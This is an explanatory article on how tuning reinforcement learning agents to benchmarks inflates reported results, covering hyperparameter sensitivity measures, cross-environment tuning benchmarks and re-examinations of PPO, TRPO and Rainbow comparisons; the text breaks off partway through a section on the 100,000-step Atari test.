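# Tuning to each benchmark versus general design in reinforcement learning

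## What does it mean to tune a reinforcement learning agent to a benchmark?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a physical machine. At each time step, it observes the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent learns only from these rewards, without being told the right action, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

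The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number such as 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its original value. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from a particular action in that state, if the agent then follows a given policy. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy, the value function or both, and training adjusts the networks' weights using the agent's experience.

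Before training starts, researchers have to decide how large each adjustment of the weights should be (the learning rate), how heavily to discount future rewards, and how often the agent should try a random action, among other things. These settings are called hyperparameters, and a complete set of values for them is a configuration. In the narrow sense, tuning an agent to a benchmark means trying several configurations, scoring each on the benchmark's environments, and keeping the best. In a wider sense, it includes every design choice that researchers make with those environments in mind.

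### Seeds and normalised scores

Two runs of the same configuration seldom end with the same score, because the networks start from random weights, the agent explores at random, and many environments contain chance events. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness, so researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see how much the results vary. *SLM Lab* (2019), a software framework for such experiments, groups runs that differ only in their seed into a trial, and an experiment runs one trial for each configuration. The variation can be large. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) reports that the agent TD3, trained with ten seeds to make a simulated four-legged body walk, had an average return of 4,372 with a standard deviation of about 1,000. A researcher who tests each configuration with only one seed can therefore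 easily choose one that scored well by chance over one that is better on average.

Raw scores are also hard to average, because each environment measures reward in its own units. In their 2024 conference paper *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White list runs of the widely used algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) that averaged about 2,312 on Halfcheetah, a simulated running task, and 33 on Swimmer, a swimming task. Swimmer would barely affect a plain average of the two. Normalising the scores puts environments on a common scale. For Atari games the usual formula is (agent's score − random play) / (human score − random play), so 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human expert. Simulated robots have no human reference, and Adkins and colleagues instead use (score − p5) / (p95 − p5), where p5 and p95 are the 5th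 and 95th percentiles of all the results they observed in that environment. The formula determines how much each environment counts in the average, so it can change which configuration scores highest.

### The benchmarks

Atari games are the best-known benchmark in the field. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connected an emulator of the Atari 2600, a games console from 1977, to a standard interface for learning agents. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. Commercial developers wrote the games for human players, so the experimenters' preferences did not shape them. Researchers typically score agents on 49 to 60 games and often train them for 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed.

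Locomotion benchmarks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The classic set comes through Gym, an interface from OpenAI. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Research Agenda for Usability and Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* that most developers of environments have since adopted Gym. It requires them to define the possible observations and actions, and to write one function that resets the environment and another that takes an action and returns the next observation and reward. In Gym's Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, the agent reads joint positions and velocities, applies forces to the joints and earns reward mainly for moving forward. The DeepMind Control Suite uses the same simulator for its own bodies and tasks. Its reward at every step lies between 0 and 1, so a standard episode of 1,000 steps yields at most 1,000.

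Meta-World has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object to a target. Because the tasks share the same arm and actions, the suite is well suited to studying agents that transfer skills between tasks. ProcGen has 16 video games with procedurally generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others it has not seen.

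### Four layers of adaptation

Researchers can fit an agent to a benchmark by setting its hyperparameters, choosing its algorithm and network, deciding how it handles inputs and rewards, or changing the training code. Two influential agents provide examples of all four. Rainbow, built at DeepMind (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017), plays Atari games. TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) controls simulated bodies in MuJoCo.

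Both share the same core step. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves its estimate of the action's value toward a target, r + γQ′(s′, a′), where a′ is the action it expects to take next. Q′ is the target network, a copy of the value network that lags behind the original. Without the lag, each update would also shift the next update's target, and the estimates can diverge.

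Tuning to a benchmark can include choosing the algorithm and the network. Rainbow chooses an action by comparing the values of all the joystick moves. A robot joint accepts any force within a range, so its actions can't all be listed and compared. TD3 therefore trains an extra network, the actor, to output an action, and two critics to estimate its value. The training target uses the lower of the two estimates because value learning tends to overestimate. Rainbow passes images through three convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, whereas TD3 feeds a short list of numbers through two plain layers of 400 and 300 units. The best algorithm varies even within one benchmark. Rainbow adds six published improvements to an older agent, DQN. When Hessel and colleagues removed one of them, exploration through random noise in the network, scores fell sharply in several games and rose slightly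 in others.

**The hyperparameter values.** Many settings exist in both agents and can be compared directly, as Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did:

| Setting | Rainbow (Atari) | TD3 (MuJoCo) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000625 | 0.001 |
| Effective target-network update interval | 8,000 steps | 200 steps |
| Past transitions per learning update | 32 | 100 |
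| Initial random steps | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Stored past transitions | 1 million | 1 million |

TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's. Their target update intervals, 8,000 steps for Rainbow and 200 for TD3, differ by a factor of 40, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Rainbow replaces its target network with a fresh copy every 32,000 frames, which is 8,000 decisions because each action lasts four frames. TD3 instead shifts the target 0.5% of the way toward the current network at a time, and the 200 is 1 divided by 0.005. Since TD3 makes that shift only at every second learning update, 400 steps would be a more accurate interval. Rainbow learns only once every four decisions, so its 8,000 steps contain 2,000 learning updates. Measured in learning updates, the ratio is about 5 to 1, which is still substantial for two agents that share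 the same core step.

Neither set of values comes from theory. Rainbow started from the settings used with each of the six improvements, then adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, one at a time. It chose the learning rate from three candidates and tried looking 1, 3 and 5 steps ahead when computing the target. Looking 3 steps ahead did best by the end of training.

Rainbow's code turns the screen grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks four successive frames so that the agent can detect motion. It also clips every reward to lie between −1 and 1. A 500-point bonus then counts the same as a 10-point one, so the agent is no longer trained to maximize exactly the score on which researchers judge it. But clipping lets a single learning rate serve many games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, note that a roughly uniform reward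 scale makes it easier to find settings that work across games. Here, adapting to Atari as a whole removes some of the need to adapt to each game. Other settings in Rainbow also depend on the clipping. For example, its value network predicts a distribution of returns between −10 and 10, a range that would make little sense for raw scores in the thousands.

Researchers have also scaled rewards separately for individual MuJoCo tasks. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared their agent with SAC (soft actor-critic), a rival algorithm, they followed SAC's designers and multiplied its rewards by 3 on Walker2d and Ant, leaving them unchanged on the other tasks.

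Some choices appear in the training code but not in any equation. The Atari code that Rainbow inherits treats the loss of one life as the end of an episode during training. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, because the life signal is game-specific information and can lower scores. TD3's code distinguishes episodes that end because the body falls over, after which no more reward can come, from episodes that run out of time. It also begins with 10,000 purely random steps on HalfCheetah and Ant but 1,000 on the other tasks, which is the only setting that TD3 varies by environment.

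These layers can affect an agent's results more than the idea that gives the algorithm its name. The 2018 TD3 experiments included a re-tuned version of DDPG, the algorithm TD3 is based on. This version used TD3's network layout, learning rates and exploration noise but none of the three changes that define TD3. Its return on HalfCheetah was 8,577, compared with 3,306 for the public implementation of DDPG used as a baseline. On Hopper, the same tuning did slightly worse than the baseline, with a return of 1,860 compared with 2,020.

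### From one configuration to dozens of settings

Early work in deep reinforcement learning aimed to avoid adapting agents to each task. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN agent, which combined value learning with a deep network, played 49 Atari games with the same algorithm, network and hyperparameters, and performed at a level comparable to a professional human games tester. The agent trained from scratch on each game, so only the learning procedure was shared across games. Two years later, Rainbow also used identical settings on 57 games, and its median human-normalised score was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN.

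Meanwhile, the number of hyperparameters grew. Adkins and colleagues counted them in prominent algorithms, leaving out those that describe the network's architecture. Q-learning, the 1989 method behind DQN, has 3: a learning rate, a rate of random exploration and a discount factor. DQN has 16. Prioritised replay, which makes the agent revisit surprising experiences more often, brought the number to 20, and Rainbow's additions brought it to 25. Agent57, an Atari agent from 2020, has 34. Other families of algorithms show the same growth. DreamerV3, which trains on a learned model of its environment, has 41.

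A count of this kind is a rough guide, because it depends on which settings a paper lists, and many of them may hardly affect the score. Nobody searches the whole space, since five candidate values for each of Rainbow's 25 hyperparameters would give about 3 × 10^17 configurations, and a single Rainbow run on one game took around ten days on one graphics processor. Researchers instead use inherited defaults and adjust a few settings by hand, which makes it hard to know afterwards how much tuning went into a published score.

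### Per-environment and cross-environment tuning

DQN's shared configuration came from cross-environment tuning, in which researchers look for the one configuration that does best on average over a set of environments. Per-environment tuning selects the best configuration separately for each environment. Adkins and colleagues tested 625 configurations of PPO, made of five values for each of four hyperparameters, on the two tasks from earlier. One configuration scored near the top on Halfcheetah but did badly on Swimmer. Another was in the top quarter on both and had the best average. Cross-environment tuning would choose the second configuration for both tasks. Per-environment tuning would choose the best configuration for each task, so it can never score lower on the same set of candidates. The formal measure of hyperparameter sensitivity is based on the gap between the two scores.

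Machado and colleagues found that some Atari papers selected hyperparameters on the entire suite of games, while others optimised them game by game. Both kinds of result can appear in the same table of normalised scores, even though a per-game score depends on a search that a user would have to repeat for a new problem. Tuning across environments has since grown in scope. In 2025, Fujimoto and colleagues ran one configuration on 118 environments from four benchmarks.

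A shared configuration can still fit its benchmark too closely if researchers choose it using the same games they evaluate it on. Bellemare and colleagues, who created the Atari benchmark, foresaw this problem, so they tuned their agents on five games and tested them on 50 others drawn at random from a longer list. One of their methods, which tried to identify objects on the screen and track their movement, performed reasonably on the five tuning games but much worse on the unseen ones.

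## How can dependence on per-task tuning be measured?

Adkins and colleagues define an algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity as the gap between its per-environment and cross-environment tuned scores. An algorithm with low sensitivity has at least one configuration that comes close to its best scores in every tested environment, while a highly sensitive algorithm reaches its best scores only if researchers retune it for each environment.

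### Computing the sensitivity score

For this calculation, the researchers first run each configuration from a grid of candidates in every environment with many seeds. A run's score is its average return over all of training, so it depends on how fast the agent learns and how good it becomes. Adkins and colleagues also tried using only the final 1,000 steps, but found that score noisy because performance can collapse in the middle or at the end of a run.

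The researchers average each configuration's results over the seeds in each environment, then apply the percentile normalisation from the previous section. Γ(e, h) is the normalised score of configuration h in environment e. A result at the 5th percentile becomes 0 and one at the 95th becomes 1, so the very best configurations score a little above 1. Adkins and colleagues preferred percentiles to the minimum and maximum because percentiles vary less by chance. A score of 1 means that a configuration did about as well as the best others in the experiment, which may be far from the best possible play.

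Sensitivity, written Φ, is then a difference of two terms:

Φ = average over e of [max over h of Γ(e, h)] − max over h of [average over e of Γ(e, h)]

Both terms contain a maximum and an average, in opposite orders. In the left-hand term, each environment picks its own best configuration before the averaging. In the right-hand term, the averaging comes first, so one configuration has to serve all the environments. Suppose an algorithm has three candidate configurations and two environments:

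| Configuration | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Best for each environment | 0.9 (A) | 0.8 (B) | 0.85 |

Per-environment tuning gives 0.85 and the best single configuration gives 0.65, so Φ is 0.20. Configuration C is the best fixed choice even though it is not the best in either environment. Φ is never negative, and it is zero when one configuration is the best in every environment. It is also zero for an algorithm that scores 0.1 with every configuration in every environment, so a low Φ is hard to interpret without also knowing the algorithm's performance.

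### Plotting performance against sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues plot each algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity on the horizontal axis and its per-environment tuned score on the vertical axis. A reference algorithm is at the centre, and a line with a slope of 1 runs through it. A modified algorithm falls into one of five regions, depending on its position relative to the reference algorithm and the line.

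| Region | Per-environment tuned score | Sensitivity | Score of the best single configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| 2 | Higher | Higher, by a smaller amount | Higher |
| 3 | Lower | Lower, by a larger amount | Higher |
| 4 | Higher | Higher, by a larger amount | Lower |
| 5 | Lower | Higher | Lower |

The last column follows from the definition of Φ, because the best single configuration's score equals the tuned score minus Φ, so any modification above the diagonal raises it. A modification in region 4 looks like progress in a paper that tunes for each environment, but anyone who has to use one configuration for every environment would be better off with the original algorithm.

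### Does normalisation make PPO easier to tune?

The researchers tried the method on PPO, which, like TD3, trains an actor and a critic. PPO updates its policy using the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Advantages grow with the size of the rewards, and many practitioners believe that normalising such quantities makes PPO easier to tune, much as reward clipping does for Atari agents.

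Adkins and colleagues compared plain PPO with six variants. Three normalise the advantage. The common version subtracts each small batch's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, and the other two use percentile scaling from DreamerV3, with and without a lower bound on the divisor. A fourth compresses the critic's targets with symlog, a function similar to a logarithm. The last two normalise the agent's observations, one with a running mean and standard deviation and the other with symlog.

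The 625 PPO configurations from the previous section varied four hyperparameters: the actor's step size; the critic's step size; the entropy coefficient, which weights a bonus for keeping the policy random; and λ, which sets how far ahead the training targets use observed rewards before relying on the critic's estimates. The researchers ran every configuration with 200 seeds in five simulated locomotion environments: Ant, Halfcheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d. Across the seven versions of PPO, they did over 4.3 million runs of 3 million steps each, equivalent to about 4.5 years of computing on a single graphics processor. They excluded configurations that diverged in more than 10% of their runs.

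None of the six variants raised the tuned score while lowering sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalisation raised both the score and sensitivity. The common batch version falls in region 2 because its performance rose by more than its sensitivity, while both percentile-scaling variants fall in region 4. Symlog on the critic's targets lowered the tuned score and may have raised sensitivity slightly, although Adkins and colleagues point out that rewards in these five environments may not differ enough in size for symlog to help. Normalising the observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell.

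So at least for advantage normalisation, part of the gain depended on tuning for each environment. The evidence covers one algorithm on five rather similar tasks, but the finding doesn't depend on any one of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis five times, leaving out a different environment each time, the variants moved somewhat but mostly stayed in the same regions.

### Which hyperparameters need tuning?

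Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even if one needs only a new learning rate for each environment and the other needs new values for a dozen interacting settings. Adkins and colleagues therefore propose another measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which is the smallest number of hyperparameters a user must tune per environment to keep at least 95% of the per-environment tuned score. The other hyperparameters stay at their values in the best single configuration.

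In the example above, the best single configuration is C, and the target is 95% of 0.85, or about 0.81. Using A in environment 1 and C in environment 2 gives only 0.75, as does using C in environment 1 and B in environment 2. To reach the target, the user needs A in environment 1 and B in environment 2. If A and B differ from C only in their learning rates, the effective dimensionality is 1. If A differs from C in its learning rate and B differs in its entropy coefficient, it is 2. Φ is 0.20 in both cases.

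For plain PPO, λ was the most useful single hyperparameter to tune. The best pair was λ and the entropy coefficient, and the best set of three added the critic's step size. With percentile scaling, the critic's step size was the most useful single hyperparameter. Some variants gained almost nothing from tuning a fourth hyperparameter, while others improved almost linearly up to all four. Although the two percentile-scaling variants fall in the same region of the plane, the one with the lower bound scored higher when the researchers tuned only a few hyperparameters.

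This measure gives the number of settings to tune, but a practitioner moving to a new game may want to know whether a particular setting's old value will still be good. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) designed the THC score (Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency) for that purpose in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They rank the candidate values of one hyperparameter in each environment, giving values with overlapping results an averaged rank. For each value, they divide the difference between its highest and lowest rank by the number of values minus one. The THC score is the average of these quotients. If A, B and C in the example were three values of one hyperparameter, and their results did not overlap, A and B would swap first and last place between the environments while C stayed in the middle, giving a score of (1 +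 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues made about 108,000 training runs with two Atari agents, DER and DrQ(ε), on 26 games. THC scores were below 0.5 between the two agents, so good hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one to the other. The scores were highest between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes (how many stored transitions the agent learns from at a time) on Kangaroo could be the reverse of the ranking on Gopher. Because THC uses ranks, it doesn't measure how many points an agent loses with a wrong value, but Φ does. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) uses "sensitivity" in another sense, to mean each hyperparameter's share of the total rank correlation between settings and scores.

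### The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting benchmark

Few groups can afford millions of runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a cheaper test that looks only at the best single configuration. (They renamed it the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark in the conference version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*.) The procedure has two stages:

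1. In the preliminary sweep, the researcher runs every configuration in every environment with a few seeds, perhaps three. After normalising the scores, the researcher picks the configuration with the highest average across environments.
2. In the re-evaluation, the researcher runs only that configuration, with many new seeds in each environment, and reports those results.

The normalisation differs from that of Adkins and colleagues. A result's normalised score is the fraction of all recorded results in the same environment that it beats, counting every run of every algorithm and configuration. A score of 0.25 means the agent beat only a quarter of the other runs.

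Per-environment tuning requires a reliable estimate for every configuration in every environment, whereas the benchmark requires only a reliable average for each configuration across environments. Three seeds in each of 28 environments provide 84 runs for that average. The re-evaluation then takes the same amount of compute however many configurations the researcher tried.

To find out how much small samples distort the ranking of algorithms, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times for each configuration on six small control problems and treated the resulting ranking as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing smaller samples from the same data. In each simulated paper, they tuned every algorithm separately for each environment and checked whether the ranking was correct. The table gives the share of simulated papers with an incorrect ranking.

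| Environment | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Even 30 runs, more than most papers use, gave a wrong ranking on Acrobot about one time in five. One reason is that results often fall into separate clusters. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN on Cartpole with common default settings, about 70% of the runs had returns around 20 and the other 30% around 250. With three seeds, all the runs would land in the low cluster about a third of the time. With a larger sample, the average would be a middling return that individual runs hardly ever produce.

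With three runs per configuration in the sweep and 250 in the re-evaluation, the benchmark ranked the four algorithms correctly overall in all 10,000 simulated papers. It took about 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for per-environment tuning with ten runs. The two error rates are not quite comparable, because ordering four algorithms by their average over six environments is easier than ordering them within each one. The benchmark's results for individual environments were less consistent.

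The benchmark can also expose failures that per-environment tuning hides. DeepQ, a version of DQN with a different loss function, looked reliable on all six environments when tuned separately for each. With the single configuration that worked best across all six, it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Patterson and colleagues also tried choosing configurations on two randomly selected environments and testing on all six. The ranking of the algorithms then changed a great deal from one simulated paper to the next, even with 100 runs per configuration.

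Patterson and colleagues then used the method to compare two kinds of exploration noise. DDPG, the algorithm that TD3 builds on, explores by adding random noise to its actions. It originally used Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random nudge resembles the previous one, so a robot keeps pushing in one direction for a while. Later researchers switched to independent Gaussian noise and saw no difference, but nobody had tested this carefully. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 configurations on the 28 environments of the DeepMind Control Suite with three runs each, then ran the selected configuration 30 times per environment. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise did better in only 10 of the 28 environments, with a large gain in just one, and the overall averages showed no meaningful difference. This is good evidence about a shared configuration, but one kind of noise might still do better on a particular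 robot after separate tuning.

### Scoring randomly sampled configurations

An older proposal removes the search for a good configuration altogether. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) object to the "tune-and-report" method, in which researchers search for good hyperparameters and publish only the results of the best ones. Their extreme example is an algorithm that counts every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. A long enough search would find an excellent policy, and readers would credit the algorithm with a score that came from the search.

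One approach is to require a complete definition of each algorithm, so that it needs no input except basic facts about the environment, such as the number of actions. If nobody knows how to set a hyperparameter, the definition includes a range of values, and each run draws one at random. An algorithm that works only in a narrow part of its range then fails often, and those failures count in its score.

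Jordan and colleagues compare results across environments using performance percentiles. A result's score is the probability that a run of a reference algorithm does no better in the same environment. The choice of reference and the weight of each environment come from a two-player game, in which one player picks an algorithm to maximize the score and the other picks an environment and a reference to minimize it. At the game's equilibrium, an algorithm can't gain an advantage from a benchmark that contains many tasks of the kind it is good at.

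One study ran each of 11 algorithms 10,000 times on each of 15 small environments. The top two algorithms scored 0.46 and 0.44, and the next best scored 0.16. Both of the top two use Parl2, which adjusts the learning rate during training so that nobody has to choose one. All the algorithms could do almost perfectly with good settings, and they differed mainly in how often a random configuration did well and how often it diverged. PPO came last with 0.05, but the confidence intervals for places 3 to 11 overlap, so their order is uncertain.

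This measure comes closest to the situation of somebody with a new problem and no idea where to start, though few users are in exactly that situation. Adkins and colleagues object that random sampling does not reflect how practitioners tune, and Patterson and colleagues note that somebody still has to choose a sensible distribution to sample from. If the range includes learning rates that are far too large, an algorithm with an excellent, well-known default will score poorly. Jordan and colleagues would see that as a reason to include the default in the algorithm's definition.

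### What the numbers depend on

All of these measures depend on the environments, candidate configurations and normalisation method as well as the algorithm. Adkins and colleagues say this about their own metrics, and the worked example shows how much these choices can matter.

If the researcher adds a third environment so easy that A, B and C all score 0.9, the per-environment average becomes 0.87 and the best single configuration's average becomes 0.73. Φ then falls from 0.20 to 0.13 although the algorithm is the same, so somebody could make an algorithm look robust by adding easy environments. Percentile normalisation partly protects against this by stretching the small differences between configurations in an easy environment until they fill most of the scale. With few seeds, however, those differences may be mostly due to chance.

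Φ also depends on the grid of configurations searched. Without configuration C, the best average for a single configuration in the original example would be 0.60, and Φ would rise to 0.25. If a finer grid included a configuration that scored 0.85 and 0.75, Φ would drop to 0.05. Two published values of Φ are therefore comparable only if they come from the same environments and similar searches.

Noise also makes Φ hard to measure, because Φ depends on picking the best of many averages. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), a study of agents that learn in versions of the online game Agar.io, tuned three algorithms on each of several mini-games and then tried the settings on the others. PPO often collapsed with settings from a different mini-game, while DQN's peak performance hardly changed. SAC sometimes did better with another mini-game's settings than with its own. With reliable estimates and the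 same candidates, the search would have found those better settings. The study could run only three seeds per configuration, which it suggests as one cause.

Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, used Φ to compare versions of SAC in about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks, but they criticise Φ for favouring weak algorithms. If every score in the worked example were halved, Φ would also halve, to 0.10, yet per-environment tuning would still account for 24% of the tuned score. They therefore divide Φ by the tuned score. On the seven tasks with continuous actions, this relative sensitivity was 0.379 for PPO, 0.175 for standard SAC and 0.138 for their strongest SAC variant, which trains its critic on longer stretches of stored experience.

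Kleuker and colleagues sampled configurations from a region around one they had tuned for SAC, and they warn that centring the region elsewhere could change how the methods rank. PPO's high figure may partly reflect the choice of region.

Kleuker and colleagues also measure how well a shared configuration does on an environment that played no part in choosing it, which Φ leaves out. They leave out one task at a time, choose the configuration that does best on the remaining tasks, and score it on the task they left out. In the two-environment example, tuning on environment 2 selects B, which scores 0.4 on environment 1, and tuning on environment 1 selects A, which scores 0.3 on environment 2. The average is 0.35, far below the 0.65 that the best single configuration reached, though this is a harsh test with only two environments. On the continuous tasks, their strongest variant kept about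 75% of its tuned score, while PPO lost more than half. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) similarly recommends that researchers state which environments they used for training and which for evaluation, ideally with no overlap, and compare algorithms only on the evaluation set.

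## How much of a reported improvement comes from tuning?

A paper that introduces a reinforcement learning algorithm usually reports a higher score than an older algorithm, the baseline. Part of the difference may come from the new idea, part from settings that suit the new algorithm better than the baseline, and part from luck with the random seeds. Researchers have tried to separate these by changing the settings while keeping the idea fixed, retuning the baseline, and running one configuration many times.

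### Networks and code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tested four continuous-control algorithms by changing one setting at a time and leaving the others at their defaults. They trained every version with five seeds for 2 million steps. The table shows the results for PPO and DDPG when only the size of the policy network changed.

| Task | Layers in the policy network | PPO | DDPG |
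|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 64 and 64 units | 2,790 | 1,632 |
| Hopper | 400 and 300 units | 61 | 1,419 |
| HalfCheetah | 64 and 64 units | 2,201 | 4,198 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 and 300 units | −1,180 | 5,579 |

On Hopper, PPO beats the other algorithm with the small network and loses to it with the large one. The choice of network therefore determines the winner, even in a seemingly fair comparison where both algorithms use the same network. Henderson and colleagues found that an update with the large network changed the policy about 33 times as much as one with the small network, so PPO would probably need a different learning rate with the large network.

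They also compared three public implementations of TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), the algorithm that PPO was meant to improve on. With the same hyperparameters, the three scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper they scored 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828, so the implementation that did worst on HalfCheetah did best on Hopper. A new algorithm that scored 1,000 on HalfCheetah would beat two of the three, so whether it appeared to improve on TRPO would depend on which one was used as the baseline.

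### PPO's lead over TRPO

The 2017 paper that introduced PPO used the version of the TRPO code that scored 205 on HalfCheetah, which raises the question of where PPO's reported advantage came from. Both algorithms collect experience with the current policy and then use it to improve that policy. The experience is reliable only for evaluating policies similar to the one that produced it, so each update has to be small. TRPO keeps updates small by explicitly limiting the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the old and new policies. Enforcing that limit takes a lot of computation.

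PPO replaces the limit with a simpler device. For each action taken, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a good action 50% more likely earns no more credit than making it 20% more likely, so the policy has little reason to move further.

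In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined OpenAI's PPO code and found nine additions that the PPO paper mentioned only in passing or not at all. These include rescaling rewards, normalising observations, lowering the learning rate during training and starting the networks from specially scaled weights. The TRPO baseline had none of these, although most would work with any policy gradient algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues therefore built PPO and TRPO both with and without the additions, tuned each version by grid search, and trained at least 80 agents for every estimate.

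| Algorithm | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison is between PPO with the extras and TRPO without them, and on Hopper PPO leads by 470 points. The lead shrinks to 99 points if neither algorithm has the extras and to 47 if both do, so the extras account for roughly 80% to 90% of it. On Walker2d, PPO leads by 501 points in the usual comparison and by 242 if both algorithms have the extras, but it has no lead if neither does. On Humanoid, a simulated body with arms and legs, TRPO with the extras beats PPO by 224 points.

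Engstrom and colleagues conclude that the extras matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. The Hopper results fit this conclusion well. They fit less well on Humanoid, where the gap between the two algorithms is large and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Tuning may explain part of that gap, because the search for TRPO's configuration also covered the extras, while PPO kept the values that came with OpenAI's code.

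They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched again over the extras. The unclipped version scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly above standard PPO, and 2,371 on Hopper, slightly below it. On Walker2d it reached only 2,867, so clipping may still help there. The effect may be so modest because the new policy equals the old one at the start of an update, so every ρ is 1 and clipping doesn't change the first step. How far the policy then moves depends largely on the learning rate. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping was supposed to enforce.

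### More than 50 choices in one agent

In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) extended this approach to over 50 design choices. They collected the choices from papers and popular code, built them into a single agent, and trained more than 250,000 agents on five locomotion tasks. Sampling all the choices at random hardly ever produced an agent that learned, so they sampled one group of related choices at a time and kept the rest at a competitive configuration close to PPO's defaults. They included the learning rate in every group because it interacts with so many other choices.

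To judge one option, such as an activation function, they took the 95th percentile of scores among the sampled configurations that used it. This is roughly the best score a researcher could expect after trying 20 random configurations of the other choices in the group. The method therefore compares options after equal tuning, unlike changing one setting at a time.

Starting the last layer of the policy network with much smaller weights, a choice that papers rarely mention, had one of the strongest effects, raising the score on Humanoid by 66%. In the experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, PPO's whole lead over plain TRPO on that task was 38%, although the two studies measure performance differently. Normalising the value function's targets was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d. Clipping the value function's updates, one of the nine extras in OpenAI's code,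 lowered scores at every threshold. Normalising the advantage in each batch made little difference, although Adkins and colleagues found that it raised PPO's tuned score.

PPO's central idea is its policy loss, the formula that turns experience into a policy update, and it did rather well in a direct comparison. Andrychowicz and colleagues put six policy losses into the same agent with the same extras. PPO's was the best on four of the five tasks and among the best on HalfCheetah. When each loss had its own best settings, PPO's was still the best on Humanoid and Ant, the two hardest tasks, and among the best on the other three. The original PPO paper didn't use Humanoid or Ant, so its default settings can't have been fitted to them. However, the rest of the agent started from values close to PPO's defaults, which may have helped PPO's loss.

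The two losses that place no limit on how far the policy moves did worst on every task. TRPO was not among the six, so these results don't contradict those of Engstrom and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that PPO performs well partly because it limits the size of its updates, but that how it limits them matters less than the 2017 comparison implied.

### Rainbow on 100,000 steps

Tuning can also mislead when researchers tune the baseline for a different task. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced a test that gives an agent only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 Atari games. It also introduced SimPLe, an agent whose world model is a network that learns to predict the game's coming frames and rewards. SimPLe plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains the world model, trains its policy for about 800,000 steps inside the model's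 predictions, and then returns to the real game. The paper reported that SimPLe outperformed Rainbow, then the leading model-free agent.

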